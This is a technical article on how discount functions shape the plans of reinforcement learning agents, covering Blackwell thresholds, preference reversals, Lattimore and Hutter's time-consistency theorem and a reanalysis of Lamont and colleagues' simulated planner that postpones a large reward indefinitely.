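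Bounds on the threshold therefore need limits on the numbers in the problem. Let the environment have n states, let all rewards be whole numbers between −W and W, and let all transition probabilities be multiples of 1/M, so that M = 1 means a deterministic environment. Grand-Clément and Petrik obtained the first bound that needs no further assumptions about how the states are connected. For deterministic environments, it puts the distance between the threshold and 1 at more than

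1 / (2·N^(N/2+2)·(L+1)^N), with N = 2n − 1 and L = 2nW·4^n.

The last crossing of any two policies is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and 1 is also a root of it. A theorem from number theory limits how close two different roots of such a polynomial can be, and so limits how close the last crossing can be to 1. The resulting bound is extremely conservative. With 10 states and rewards up to 10, it guarantees a distance from 1 of only about 10^(−173). Ordinary computer arithmetic would round a discount factor that close to 1 to exactly 1.

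Allamigeon and colleagues improve the bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which is enough to find the threshold. This gives polynomials of about half the degree, with smaller coefficients. They state the result in terms of the discount rate ρ, where γ = 1/(1+ρ). At the threshold,

ρ ≥ 1 / (4W·M^(n−1)·B),

where B is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 items, rounded down. For the same deterministic example with 10 states and rewards up to 10, B is 462 and ρ is at least 1/18,480. A discount factor of 0.99995 is then high enough for any such environment.

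When transitions are random, the threshold can lie much closer to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct an example in which the agent can either stay put for zero reward or take a negative reward to attempt a chain of states. Each step along the chain succeeds with probability 1/M, and a failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent reaches the end, it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With 10 states, a success probability of 1/2 at each step and a reward of −1 per attempt, the agent must succeed at nine steps in a row, and the attempt is worthwhile only when γ is above 0.998. Each additional state roughly halves the distance between the threshold and 1, so with 20 states the threshold is about 0.999998.

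In these examples, ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/M^(n−1), as in the general bound, so this factor in the bound cannot be improved. But a large gap remains. For 10 states, even odds and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound allows ρ as small as 1/946,176, while ρ in the example is about 1/520.

In deterministic environments, finding a high Blackwell threshold amounts to finding a polynomial with a root close to 1. The agent can either stand still for no reward or go round a loop whose rewards are the polynomial's coefficients, and the loop is better exactly when the polynomial is positive at γ. A loop with rewards 3, −10 and 8 is better than standing still below γ = 0.5 and above γ = 0.75, so its Blackwell threshold is 0.75. With W fixed, 1/ρ in the best examples of Allamigeon and colleagues grows like the exponential of a constant times (n log n)^(1/3), while their upper bound grows like the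 exponential of a constant times √n·log n, a gap they consider hard to close.

If only the long-run average matters, a much lower discount factor is enough. For a deterministic environment with 100 states and rewards up to 10, Allamigeon and colleagues' upper bound on the 1/ρ needed is about 6.7 million for average reward, compared with about 8·10^30 from their general formula for Blackwell optimality. The second bound is larger because a Blackwell-optimal policy must also correctly account for temporary gains and losses that do not affect the average.

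γ also has a last interval at the other end of its range, next to 0. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the optimal policies at γ = 0 as the ones that are optimal for every sufficiently small γ. Turner shows that these policies rank reward streams as a dictionary ranks words, by the first reward, and by the second only if the first is tied. A hyperbolic agent with a very large κ also compares the immediate rewards first, but if they are tied, it divides each later reward by its delay and compares the sums. Offered 1 after one step or 5 after three, an exponential agent with γ close to 0 takes the 1. The hyperbolic agent waits for the 5, because 5/3 is more than 1.

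For a hyperbolic agent with p = 1 and a finite search depth, the smallest critical value of κ is the counterpart of the Blackwell threshold. Below it, the agent follows a plan with the highest undiscounted total reward within its search depth. This value can be arbitrarily small. For example, an agent choosing between a reward of 10 now and 11 after d steps switches from waiting to taking the 10 as κ rises past 0.1/d, which is 0.001 when d = 100.

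### How abrupt is the change?

The change is gradual when measured by the agent's own discount weights. At a critical value of κ, the agent is indifferent between the two plans, and near that value it loses little by choosing the wrong one. With κ = 0.49, an agent that takes the 4 when it should wait for the 10 loses 0.05 in discounted value. If the alternative is 100 after 48 steps, it loses 0.08.

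For anyone who doesn't discount rewards, the same mistake loses 6 in the first case and 96 in the second. An observer who discounts only slightly, with γ = 0.99, reaches a similar conclusion, because the 10 after three steps is still worth 9.70. The choice may therefore matter a great deal to an employer, a program's designer or the agent's own later self, even though the agent values the options almost equally when it decides.

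An agent that becomes more patient can end up with a smaller undiscounted total. For example, the stream (3, 0, 8) totals 11 and the stream (0, 10, 0) totals 10. An exponential agent whose γ rises from 0.49 to 0.51 switches from the first to the second and collects less. Likewise, a hyperbolic agent whose κ falls from 1.1 to 0.9 switches from (1, 0, 6) to (0, 6, 0), and its total drops from 7 to 6.

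A new plan does not always extend far beyond the old one, either. Suppose an investment pays √(1+d) when cashed in after d steps. With hyperbolic weights, the best wait is about 1/κ − 2 steps, as long as κ is below 0.5. The agent plans to wait 3 steps at κ = 0.2, 8 steps at κ = 0.1 and 18 steps at κ = 0.05. Crossing a critical value of κ changes the planned wait by only one step. For example, waiting 8 steps is best for κ between about 0.095 and 0.105.

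Now suppose the agent can cash in the same investment only immediately, for 1, or after 24 steps, for 5. The planned horizon then jumps by 24 steps at a single critical steepness, κ = 1/6. A large jump like this can happen when there is a gap in time between the options, such as when a reward arrives only at the end of a long task. It can also happen when there are options in between, if they are too poor to be the best at any steepness.

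A small change in the rewards can also change the plan. An agent with κ = 0.49 waits for the 10, but not if the immediate reward rises from 4 to 4.1. Near a critical value, a small error in the estimated rewards has the same effect as a small change in κ. Turner shows that if the rewards come from a continuous probability distribution, the chance that any particular γ is exactly a critical value is zero. An agent may still be close enough to a critical value for small errors in its estimates to change the plan.

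The jump also depends on the agent always picking the better plan, however small the difference. If the agent chooses partly at random, but favours the better plan more strongly as the difference grows, the probability that it waits rises gradually as κ falls and passes one half at κ = 0.5. Each choice still commits the agent to one plan, but the shift between plans appears gradual over many choices.

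## When do preferences reverse as a reward comes closer?

An agent's plan can change even when its steepness κ stays the same, because rewards come closer as time passes. Take a smaller reward S that is due after t steps and a larger reward L that is due D steps after that. To an exponential agent, the smaller reward is worth Sγ^t and the larger one Lγ^(t+D). The agent prefers the larger reward when

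Lγ^(t+D) > Sγ^t, which simplifies to Lγ^D > S.

Under exponential discounting, the values of both rewards grow by the same factor, 1/γ, with every step that passes, so the agent's preference between them cannot reverse. An agent with γ = 0.95 per day prefers a reward of 110 to a reward of 100 that comes a day earlier, however far away both are, because 110 × 0.95 = 104.5. An agent with γ = 0.9 per day always prefers the 100, because 110 × 0.9 = 99.

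A hyperbolic agent with p = 1 prefers the larger reward when

L/(1+κ(t+D)) > S/(1+κt).

Multiplying by both denominators and collecting terms gives

(L−S)(1+κt) > κSD,

and solving for t gives

t > t*, where t* = SD/(L−S) − 1/κ.

The agent therefore prefers the larger reward as long as the smaller one is more than t* steps away. At t* steps, the agent values the two equally, and when the smaller reward is closer than that, the agent prefers it. Both values grow as the rewards approach, but the value of the smaller, nearer reward grows by a larger percentage at each step, so it can overtake the other.

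A reversal happens only if t* is above zero, which means that κ must be above

κ = (L−S)/(SD).

This is the critical steepness from the previous section, for a choice between S now and L after D steps. An agent with a κ below it never reverses its preference, because it still prefers to wait when the smaller reward is available immediately.

### 100 or 110 a day later

Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. With S = 100, L = 110 and D = 1 day, the formula gives t* = 10 − 1/κ days, and the critical steepness is 0.1 per day. An agent with κ = 0.25 per day switches to the smaller reward 6 days before it is due.

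| Days until the 100 | Value of the 100 | Value of the 110 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.76 | 12.57 | 110 |
| 10 | 28.57 | 29.33 | 110 |
| 7 | 36.36 | 36.67 | 110 |
| 6 | 40.00 | 40.00 | either |
| 5 | 44.44 | 44.00 | 100 |
| 1 | 80.00 | 73.33 | 100 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 88.00 | 100 |

A steeper agent reverses earlier, at 8 days before the smaller reward for κ = 0.5 and 9 days for κ = 1. But no hyperbolic agent with p = 1 reverses more than 10 days before it, however large κ is. When κ is very large, the weight at delay 11 is almost exactly 10/11 of the weight at delay 10, so 110 at delay 11 is worth almost exactly as much as 100 at delay 10. For any smaller κ, the ratio is closer to 1, so the 110 is worth more than the 100.

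So in this case, the plans an agent makes well in advance don't show how steeply it discounts. When asked a month ahead, agents with κ = 0.05, κ = 0.25 and κ = 100 all intend to wait for the 110, but on the day itself only the agent with κ = 0.05 does.

The reversal is the same kind of jump that a change in κ produces. At a distance of t days, the two rewards are worth the same to an agent with κ = 1/(10−t), provided t is below 10. This critical value is 1 at 9 days, 0.25 at 6 days and 0.1 on the day itself. The agent's κ stays the same as the reward approaches, but the critical value falls, and the plan changes when the critical value drops below the agent's κ.

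In their later paper, Lattimore and Hutter note that many people would rather have $50 in three years and three weeks than $20 in three years, but would take $20 now over $50 in three weeks. The critical steepness here is 0.5 per week, and the reversal can't come earlier than two weeks before the $20. This limit, SD/(L−S), moves closer to the reward when the gain from waiting is larger and further away when the wait is longer. If the 110 came 30 days after the 100 instead of one day after it, an agent that discounts very steeply would reverse almost 300 days ahead.

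The tail exponent p also matters. For a general p, the same derivation gives

t* = D/((L/S)^(1/p) − 1) − 1/κ.

With p = 2 and κ = 0.25, the agent's preference between the rewards of 100 and 110 reverses about 16.5 days ahead instead of 6, and the critical steepness falls from 0.1 to about 0.049.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting allows a reversal only when the smaller reward becomes immediate. While both rewards are in the future, β multiplies both values and cancels, so the agent compares S with Lδ^D, as an exponential agent would. Once the smaller reward is immediate, β applies only to the larger one, and the agent compares S with βLδ^D. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 per day, the 110 counts as 108.9 against the 100 through the day before the 100 is due, and as 65.3 on the day itself.

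A low κ prevents some reversals but never all of them. An agent with κ = 0.05 per day always prefers 110 a day later to 100. But if the later reward is 104, the agent prefers it from a distance and switches to the 100 when the 100 is five days away. For any κ above zero and any gap D, a reversal occurs whenever L is strictly between S and S(1+κD).

### Which weights keep an agent to its plan?

Time consistency is a stronger requirement than avoiding a reversal in one particular choice. A time-consistent agent still wants to carry out its earlier plan in every environment, as long as nothing unexpected has happened. Lattimore and Hutter work out exactly which weights have this property. They allow the agent to use a different list of weights at every step, with one weight for each calendar date. Their theorem is that the agent is time-consistent exactly when the weights it uses at each later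 step k are a rescaling of its original ones,

(weight of date t at step k) = α(k) × (weight of date t at step 1), for every date t from k onwards.

The factor α(k) must be positive and may differ from step to step, but at any one step it must be the same for all remaining dates.

The table shows how four discount functions fare between the first step and the second. Each function gives the current step weight 1.

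| Discount function | Weights of steps 2, 3 and 4, seen from step 1 | The same, seen from step 2 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 0.900, 0.810, 0.729 | 1.000, 0.900, 0.810 | 1.11, 1.11, 1.11 |
| Power, p = 2 | 0.250, 0.111, 0.063 | 1.000, 0.444, 0.250 | 4.00, 4.00, 4.00 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 0.500, 0.333, 0.250 | 1.000, 0.500, 0.333 | 2.00, 1.50, 1.33 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 0.594, 0.588, 0.582 | 1.000, 0.594, 0.588 | 1.68, 1.01, 1.01 |

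Preferences do not reverse under the exponential and power functions. As time passes, the hyperbolic agent increases the weight of near dates more than that of distant ones, so rewards at step 2 gain weight relative to rewards at steps 3 and 4. The quasi-hyperbolic agent gives extra weight only to the step that has just become the present.

One half of the proof is short, because multiplying all the remaining weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. Past rewards don't affect the ranking either, because the agent can no longer change them.

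For the other half, Lattimore and Hutter show that if the agent's weights at step k are not a rescaling of its weights at step 1, it will change its mind about some choice between two rewards. The relative weight of at least two dates must then differ between the two steps. Suppose the agent chooses between a reward r at the earlier date and a reward of 1 at the later one. It prefers to wait when r is smaller than the later date's weight divided by the earlier date's weight. If r lies halfway between this ratio's values at step 1 and step k, the agent prefers to wait at one step but not at the other.

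A hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 can choose a smaller reward at step 2 or a reward of 1 at step 3. Seen from step 1, the weight on step 3 is two thirds of the weight on step 2 (0.333/0.5). Seen from step 2, it is one half. The agent's preference therefore reverses if the smaller reward is between one half and two thirds, such as the midpoint, 7/12 (about 0.58). At step 1, the agent values the smaller reward at 0.29 and the larger at 0.33, so it plans to wait. At step 2, the values are 0.58 and 0.50, so it takes the smaller reward.

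A date may have zero weight at one step and positive weight at another. This happens, for example, when an agent always searches 10 steps ahead, so a new date comes within range at every step. Lattimore and Hutter handle this case by setting r to zero. The agent is then indifferent between the two options when the later date has no weight, but strictly prefers to wait when it has some. Their definition of time consistency requires the set of best policies to stay the same, so a change from indifference to strict preference is enough to violate it.

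### Why only exponential discounting passes among functions of delay

The theorem leads quickly to a result that Strotz had derived for continuous time. Suppose the weight depends only on the delay, so that the agent uses the same function D(d) at every step. A reward at delay d + 1 today will be at delay d at the next step. For the new weights to be a rescaling of the old ones, there must be a single number α with

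D(d) = α·D(d+1) for every delay d.

Each extra step of delay then multiplies the weight by the same number, 1/α. Since D(0) = 1, the weight at delay d is (1/α)^d, which is exponential discounting with γ = 1/α. Any other function of delay has at least two neighbouring ratios that differ, so the preference between some pair of rewards reverses as they come closer.

Strotz calls the exponential case the "harmony case" and illustrates it with the years 1957 and 1958. An exponential discounter gives the two years the same relative importance in 1956 as in 1957, so a decision made in 1956 about how to divide consumption between them still looks right a year later.

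His own problem concerned a consumer who spreads a fixed stock over time. The best plan equalises discounted marginal utility across dates, meaning the value today of consuming slightly more at each date. With logarithmic utility, consumption is therefore proportional to the discount weights. With κ = 1 and a stock of 110 for three periods, the consumer plans to use 60, 30 and 20. One period later, 50 is left and the weights for the two remaining periods are 1 and one half, so the new plan is to use 33.3 and 16.7 instead of 30 and 20. An exponential consumer with γ = 0.5 and a stock of 70 plans to use 40, 20 and 10, and after the first period still plans to use 20 and 10.

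The hyperbolic consumer can divide the stock as finely as he likes, so his plan shifts by only a few units, whereas the choice between 100 and 110 reverses completely.

Strotz's result doesn't apply to power discounting, because power discounting bases its weights on dates. At every step, the agent gives date t the same weight, t^(−p). Dividing the weights so that the current step has weight 1, as in the table, only rescales them. As a function of delay, the weights are hyperbolic, with a steepness that decreases as the agent ages by just enough to keep the agent to its plan.

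Lattimore and Hutter point out that, apart from irrelevant rescaling, every time-consistent agent can be built by assigning a weight to each calendar date and never revising those weights. An agent that cares equally about all rewards up to a fixed final date is therefore time-consistent, but one that always cares only about the next ten steps is not. The weights can follow any pattern and need not be sensible, so an agent that gives extra weight to every seventh day is also time-consistent.

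### How much harm can a small inconsistency do?

Computers round numbers, so even a program meant to discount exponentially may use weights that differ slightly from an exact rescaling. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such small differences do little harm. They measure harm by the regret at the first step, which is the value of the agent's original best plan minus the value of what it actually does, both calculated with the first step's weights.

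Let Δ(k) be the total difference between the weights at step k and those at step k + 1, added up over all dates from k + 1 onwards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1,

regret ≤ ε + Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T−1).

T is the earliest step from which no policy has an expected further reward above ε, again calculated with the first step's weights.

The proof bounds the loss from each change of plan and adds up the bounds. When the agent replans at step 2, its new plan is at least as good as the old one according to the new weights. The two plans' expected rewards differ by at most 1 at any date, so the new plan can be worse by at most Δ(1) according to the old weights. The same argument applies at each later step until step T, after which the agent can lose at most ε in total. For example, if rounding changes the weights by a total of 0.0001 per step, then 100 steps of replanning lose at most 0.01, plus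 ε.

The bound also applies to an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Each step adds one new date, and the weight of that date is the only difference between the old list of weights and the new one. For γ = 0.9 and a search depth of 50, the bound on the regret is about half a percent of the highest value the agent could obtain. With a depth of 10, it is just over a third, so guaranteeing near-consistency requires searching well beyond the dates that carry most of the weight.

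Rescaling the weights changes Δ but not the agent's behaviour. For an exponential agent, Δ is zero if each date keeps its original weight, and positive if the current step always gets weight 1. So before applying the bound, one should rescale the later weights to match the earlier ones as closely as possible.

For a hyperbolic agent with p = 1, a fixed κ and no end date, this does not help. Every date's weight rises as the date comes closer, and the increases at each step add up to 1, whatever the value of κ. Any other rescaling makes the distance infinite. The bound on the regret therefore grows by 1 per step, which is the highest possible reward. With κ = 0.25, the bound reaches 10 after ten steps, but the agent could have collected at most 5.4 in discounted value over those steps, so the bound cannot be used to judge how bad the agent's behaviour is.

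A known end date tightens the bound, because later dates no longer count. For a task of ten steps, the bound is 0.42 out of a possible 9.58 when κ = 0.01, which is a useful guarantee. When κ = 0.25, it is 4.6 out of a possible 5.4, which guarantees little, and when κ = 1 it exceeds the possible total. A hyperbolic agent is therefore nearly consistent over a short task if it discounts very little over that task.

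The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. An agent with κ = 0.25 that ends up with 100 instead of 110 loses 0.81 out of 12.57, or about 6 percent, when the rewards are valued from 30 days away. But the bound cannot be improved in general. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that gives no weight to the current step and full weight to nearly all later ones. At each step it moves on, intending to start collecting slightly better rewards at the next step. With T = 12, it loses almost 10, and the bound is only slightly above 10.

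The regret also depends on which step's weights are used. It measures the agent's loss under the weights from its first step, although at later steps the agent regards each change of plan as an improvement.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Economists often test for reversals by asking people about near and distant payments on the same day. In an example from *Function-coherent gambles* (Wheeler, 2025), an investment manager with κ = 0.5 per year prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in a year, but prefers $1,200 in six years to $1,000 in five. The reversal formula gives t* = 3 years, which fits both choices. The choices do not contradict each other, because the manager makes both today and they concern different payments. The manager would contradict the second choice only if asked again in five years and then taking the $1,000.

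Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse here:

- **Stationarity:** at any one time, a person's ranking of two payments depends on the amounts and on the gap between their dates, and stays the same if both dates move further away by the same amount.
- **Time invariance:** the person ranks two payments at given delays in the same way whenever the question comes up.
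- **Time consistency:** the person's ranking of two payments on fixed calendar dates does not change as time passes.

Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose a person's preferences are stationary and time-invariant, and that today she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. By stationarity, she also prefers $110 tomorrow to $100 today. By time invariance, she will have that same preference 30 days from now, when the original $100 is due immediately and the $110 is due the next day, so she will keep to her plan of waiting for the $110.

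Telling the properties apart takes three questions about the smallest payment an agent would accept to delay $100 by a week. The first two, asked today, are about $100 available immediately and $100 due in four weeks. The third, asked four weeks later, is about the second $100, which is by then available immediately. The next table shows four agents' answers, with time measured in weeks.

| Agent | Today: $100 now | Today: $100 in 4 weeks | In 4 weeks: $100 now | Properties |
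|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.8 | $125 | $125 | $125 | all three |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.25 | $125 | $112.50 | $125 | time invariance only |
| Power, p just above 1, now at step 4 | $125 | $112.50 | $112.50 | time consistency only |
| Exponential, γ rising from 0.8 to 0.89 | $125 | $125 | $112.50 | stationarity only |

The hyperbolic agent and the power agent give nearly the same answers today. Four weeks later, the power agent accepts the $112.50 it named in advance, but the hyperbolic agent wants $125. The two exponential agents also give identical answers today, but the one whose patience grows will depart from its plan. Answers from a single day therefore cannot distinguish agents that keep their plans from those that do not.

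A program that discounts rewards by a fixed function of delay satisfies time invariance by construction. If its choices today are non-stationary, it will therefore reverse a preference in some environment. For people, time invariance is an assumption, and many participants in Halevy's experiments made choices that violated it.

He suggests two reasons why it might fail. A student who doesn't yet trust an experimenter to pay may insist on money now, while caring little whether a later payment comes in four weeks or five. If the experimenter proves reliable, the student may be happy to wait when the four weeks are up. These choices look like present bias on the first day, but the student follows the original plan. Someone else may plan to wait and then run short of cash. Halevy's test classifies that person as time-inconsistent, but Lattimore and Hutter's definition doesn't necessarily, because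 the shortage may be new information that would make any sensible agent revise its plan.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, objects that time invariance is a stronger condition than it appears. His example is a person who likes an occasional glass of wine but not wine every day. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so she wants a glass today. She knows that she will drink wine in nine days, so she wants none in ten. Her preferences are not stationary, yet when the tenth day comes she will still want no wine that day. By Halevy's definition, she violates time invariance, because she wants wine today and will not want it on day ten. But her tastes are the same on both days, and only what she drank the day before differs.

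Halevy's proof is unaffected, since Halevy does not claim that a person with unchanging tastes must satisfy time invariance. The example does show that a ranking of single items can appear to reverse because of what comes before or after them. Schwarz concludes that the three properties can be applied to single items only if each item's value is independent of the others. In Lattimore and Hutter's model, the reward can depend on the history, as it does for the diner who dislikes eating the same dish twice in a row. The reward from a glass of wine then depends on whether the person drank wine the day before, so a change in the preferred drink need not come from the discount weights.

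## What happened when steepness was varied in a simulated planner?

An agent that switches once from a reward of 110 to a reward of 100 loses 10. If it faces the same choice at every step, it can repeat the switch for as long as it runs. In 2017, Lamont and colleagues built a simulation with this repeated choice to reproduce what Lattimore and Hutter had proved about discounting. They varied the discount parameters and kept the environment fixed, so their results directly test how steepness affects a plan.

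### The loop and the planner

The agent always has two actions. Action 0 gives a reward of 4 and returns the agent to the start of a loop. Action 1 moves it one step along the loop and gives no reward until the sixth move in a row, which gives 1,000 and completes the loop. Over 200 steps, an agent that always takes action 0 receives 800, while one that always takes action 1 completes the loop 33 times and receives 33,000.

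(The formal definition numbers the positions in a way that implies a seven-step loop, with 28 large rewards in 200 steps. Lamont and colleagues report 33,000 and a large reward every six steps, so the loop they ran must have had six.)

The agent, AIμ, knows the environment exactly and has nothing to learn. The simulation runs in a web browser, on software that Aslanides presents in *AIXIjs* as a framework for experiments with reinforcement learning agents. To plan, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and builds a tree from them. At each decision in a sampled future, the search picks the action with the highest score,

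score = (estimated value) / (m × reward range) + C·√(ln T / Tₐ).

Here m is the search depth, T is the number of times the search has reached this decision, and Tₐ is the number of times it has tried this action there. The second term is an exploration bonus that favours actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant C sets its size. After each sample, the search updates the estimated values along the path it took.

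For exponential and hyperbolic discounting, Lamont and colleagues used 10,000 samples per decision, a search depth of 10 and C = 0.01. For power discounting, they used 100,000 samples per decision, a depth of 7 and C = 0.001. A depth of 7 is enough for the search to reach the large reward even if the agent takes one small reward first.

Sampling makes sense in large or random environments, but this one is small and deterministic. A program could have calculated the exact value of all 1,024 ten-step plans, or all 128 seven-step plans, with less computation than the sampling took. The exact values below come from such a calculation, with the first reward at delay 0.

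Lamont and colleagues read the agent's plan off the finished tree by following the best action at each decision. They counted an action as time-inconsistent if it differed from the one planned at the previous step. They ignored older plans because the far end of a plan is unreliable. For example, an agent at the start of the loop plans 1111110000, six moves and then four small rewards, because a second large reward lies beyond its search depth. Two steps later, that reward is within that depth and the plan is 1111111111. The count excludes this change because the agent dropped the small rewards only when the cut-off moved.

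### Exponential discounting

Lamont and colleagues tried γ from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Up to 0.4, the agent took only the small reward and earned 792. From 0.6 upwards, it always took the long route and earned 33,000. At 0.5, it behaved erratically and sometimes switched between the small reward and the long route. The researchers found no time-inconsistent actions at any γ.

An exact agent is indifferent between going round the loop and staying when

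1000γ⁵ = 4(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵),

because going gives up six small rewards for one large one at delay 5. The solution is γ ≈ 0.36. If the large reward came one step later, it would be about 0.44.

| γ | Go now | Never go | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 5.7 | small rewards |
| 0.4 | 10.3 | 6.7 | small rewards |
| 0.5 | 31.4 | 8.0 | mixed |
| 0.6 | 78.2 | 9.9 | long route |

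The reported switch therefore comes too late. At γ = 0.4, the long route is already worth 1.5 times as much as staying, and at 0.5 it is worth almost four times as much. Lamont and colleagues attribute the erratic behaviour at 0.5 to an imprecise search and a small difference between the two policies. The difference is small on the scale the search uses, which divides every value by 10,000, but it is large in proportion.

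The search must also tell going now apart from a closer rival, which is to take one small reward and then go. For an exponential agent, the exact values obey a simple rule:

(go now) − (go one step later) = (1 − γ) × [(go now) − (never go)].

At γ = 0.4, this gives going now an advantage of 2.2, or about 0.0002 on the search's scale. An action that the search has tried 5,000 times out of 10,000 still has an exploration bonus of 0.0004, which is larger than that advantage, so it is not surprising that the search did not find the better action.

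The rule also explains why an exponential agent either goes at once or plans to stay, rather than postponing. The two differences have the same sign for every γ below 1, so if the agent gains by waiting one step, it gains even more by never going.

At γ = 1, the left side is zero. Within the search depth, going now is then worth 1,016, and so is waiting up to four steps first, so an exact agent has no reason to prefer any of these options. Lamont and colleagues still report that the agent took the long route at this setting, so the search must have broken the tie in favour of that route.

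### Hyperbolic discounting: the reported results

For hyperbolic discounting, p stayed at 1 and κ varied from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2. Again the total was either 792 or 33,000, with the change at κ = 1.8. At that value, the plan was 0111111000 at every step: one small reward, then the long route, then three small rewards at the end that came from the cut-off. The agent took the small reward, planned again, and arrived at the same plan, so it never started the long route. It took 200 time-inconsistent actions at κ = 1.8 and none at the other values.

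The published accounts differ on whether the agent takes the small rewards below κ = 1.8 or above it. In the full report by Lamont and colleagues, the agent takes the small rewards up to κ = 1.8 and the long route above it. This contradicts their own definition of the weights, under which a larger κ makes the agent more short-sighted. The report also gives two different plans for κ = 1.8, one of which is to take only small rewards, the plan it lists for every κ up to and including 1.8.

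The conference version, a two-page abstract that appeared two months later, reverses the direction and is the better guide to what happened. Lamont and colleagues report that the agent took the long route for κ below 1.8 and the small rewards from 1.8 upwards, with postponement at 1.8 itself. This fits the definition and removes the second contradiction, since an agent that always postpones the long route earns the same as one that never plans to take it.

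### What an exact hyperbolic agent does

An exact agent with p = 1 does not switch anywhere between κ = 1 and κ = 3. The plan to go now and the plan to take 4 once and then go differ at only three delays. Going now pays nothing at delay 0, 1,000 at delay 5 and 4 at delay 6. Going one step later pays 4, nothing and 1,000. The two are worth the same when

1000/(1+5κ) + 4/(1+6κ) = 4 + 1000/(1+6κ).

Multiplying out leaves 976κ = 120κ², so the critical steepness is 976/120, or about 8.13. (The other solution is κ = 0, where nothing is discounted and the two plans have the same total.)

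| κ | Go now | Take 4 once, then go | Never go | Earned in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168.6 | 148.2 | 11.7 | 33,000 |
| 1.8 | 101.1 | 89.5 | 8.9 | 33,000 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 57.1 | 7.2 | 33,000 |
| 8 | 24.7 | 24.6 | 5.3 | 33,000 |
| 8.13 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 5.3 | either |
| 10 | 19.8 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 800 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 800 |

Below the critical value, the agent goes round the loop forever. Above it, the best plan is always to take 4 once and then go, however large κ is. The agent never prefers to take two small rewards first, because that would delay the large reward to get a 4 that is itself one step away. It also never prefers to stay permanently.

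But the agent still stays, because taking the reward of 4 returns it to the start, where it faces the same two actions with the same weights and makes the same plan again. With κ = 10, the agent at every step values setting out at the next step (20.5) more than setting out immediately (19.8) or in two steps (18.5).

This is the preference reversal from the previous section, repeated endlessly. When the agent chose between 100 and 110, its change of mind was final because it had taken the money. In the loop, the large reward remains available, so the agent can keep intending to collect it.

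At the critical steepness, the planned horizon moves by one step, from delay 5 to delay 6. The agent still intends to collect the 1,000 after a short pause, so the plan by itself still looks far-sighted. But the reward the agent earns in 200 steps falls from 33,000 to 800.

The critical value depends on details of the set-up. It would be 5.79 if the large reward came one step later, and about 1.47 if p were 2 instead of 1. The second value is inside the range that Lamont and colleagues tested, but they state that they kept p at 1.

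Search depth affects the critical value of κ less regularly. With a depth of 16, an agent can fit in two loops whether it goes now or one step later, and the critical value is just under 10. With a depth of 12, it can fit in two only if it goes now, so postponing appears to lose the agent a whole large reward, and the critical value rises to about 30. An agent with κ = 20 therefore goes round the loop if it searches 12 steps ahead, but postpones forever if it searches 16.

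Postponement also requires that the small reward tempting the agent count as immediate. If the first reward has delay 1 instead of delay 0, the present no longer has a weight of its own, and an exact agent with p = 1 goes at once for every value of κ.

### Why did the reported switch come at 1.8?

At κ = 1.8, Lamont and colleagues recorded the plan that an exact agent follows only when κ is above 8.13. The postponement is of the right kind, but the formula does not produce it at κ = 1.8, where going now is worth 101.1 and the recorded plan is worth 89.5. Nothing in the formula sets 1.8 apart from nearby values. Postponing once lowers the value by 11.7 percent at κ = 1.6, 11.5 percent at 1.8 and 11.2 percent at 2.0.

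No published account of the experiment explains why the plans were consistent at every κ except 1.8. Lamont and colleagues repeat the result on their poster without giving a reason. The search settings may matter, since the full report ties the hyperbolic results to one version of the code and says that other versions may need different search parameters. An exact critical value would not depend on those parameters.

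Search error is therefore an obvious possible cause. The next table lists settings from both kinds of discounting, ordered by how much an exact agent gains by going now instead of one step later. The hyperbolic agent's behaviour is from the conference version.

| Setting | Gain from going now | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.6 | 27.3 | long route |
| κ = 1.0 | 20.4 | long route |
| κ = 1.6 | 13.1 | long route |
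| γ = 0.5 | 11.7 | mixed |
| κ = 1.8 | 11.6 | postpones |
| κ = 2.0 | 10.3 | small rewards |
| κ = 3.0 | 6.1 | small rewards |
| γ = 0.4 | 2.2 | small rewards |

The order is what we would expect if the search went wrong whenever the gain fell below about 12. If so, the change at κ = 1.8 occurred where the search could no longer distinguish the two actions, and it has little to do with where the better action changes.

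Three of the reported results do not fit this reading well. At γ = 1, the agent took the long route even though the gain from going now is zero.

From κ = 2.0 upwards, the recorded plan was to take only small rewards, which is not the best plan at any κ. At κ = 2.0, going for the large reward now is worth 10.8 times as much as never going. At γ = 0.6, it is worth only 7.9 times as much, yet the same search with the same settings found the long route. Leaving out the large reward is a much bigger mistake than misjudging whether to go now or next, which would be easy to understand at κ = 2.0.

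The agent's behaviour at κ = 1.8 is also oddly regular. Once an agent with this steepness has taken one step along the loop, the large reward is closer and it should finish. Random search errors would have sent the agent round the loop at least occasionally in 200 steps, as apparently happened at γ = 0.5, but the total of 792 rules out even one large reward. The cause therefore acted the same way at every step, so it was either a systematic bias in the search or something else in the program. Running the original code with an exhaustive search over the 1,024 plans would show which.

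### Power discounting

Lamont and colleagues report a single setting for power discounting, p = 1.01. For about 100 steps, the agent took only the small reward. It then began taking the long route to the large reward, going back to the small reward for a few steps after each trip. These intervals became shorter until it took only the long route. It earned 15,412, which must be 15 large rewards and 103 small ones. The researchers found no time-inconsistent actions and attribute the change to the agent's growing effective horizon.

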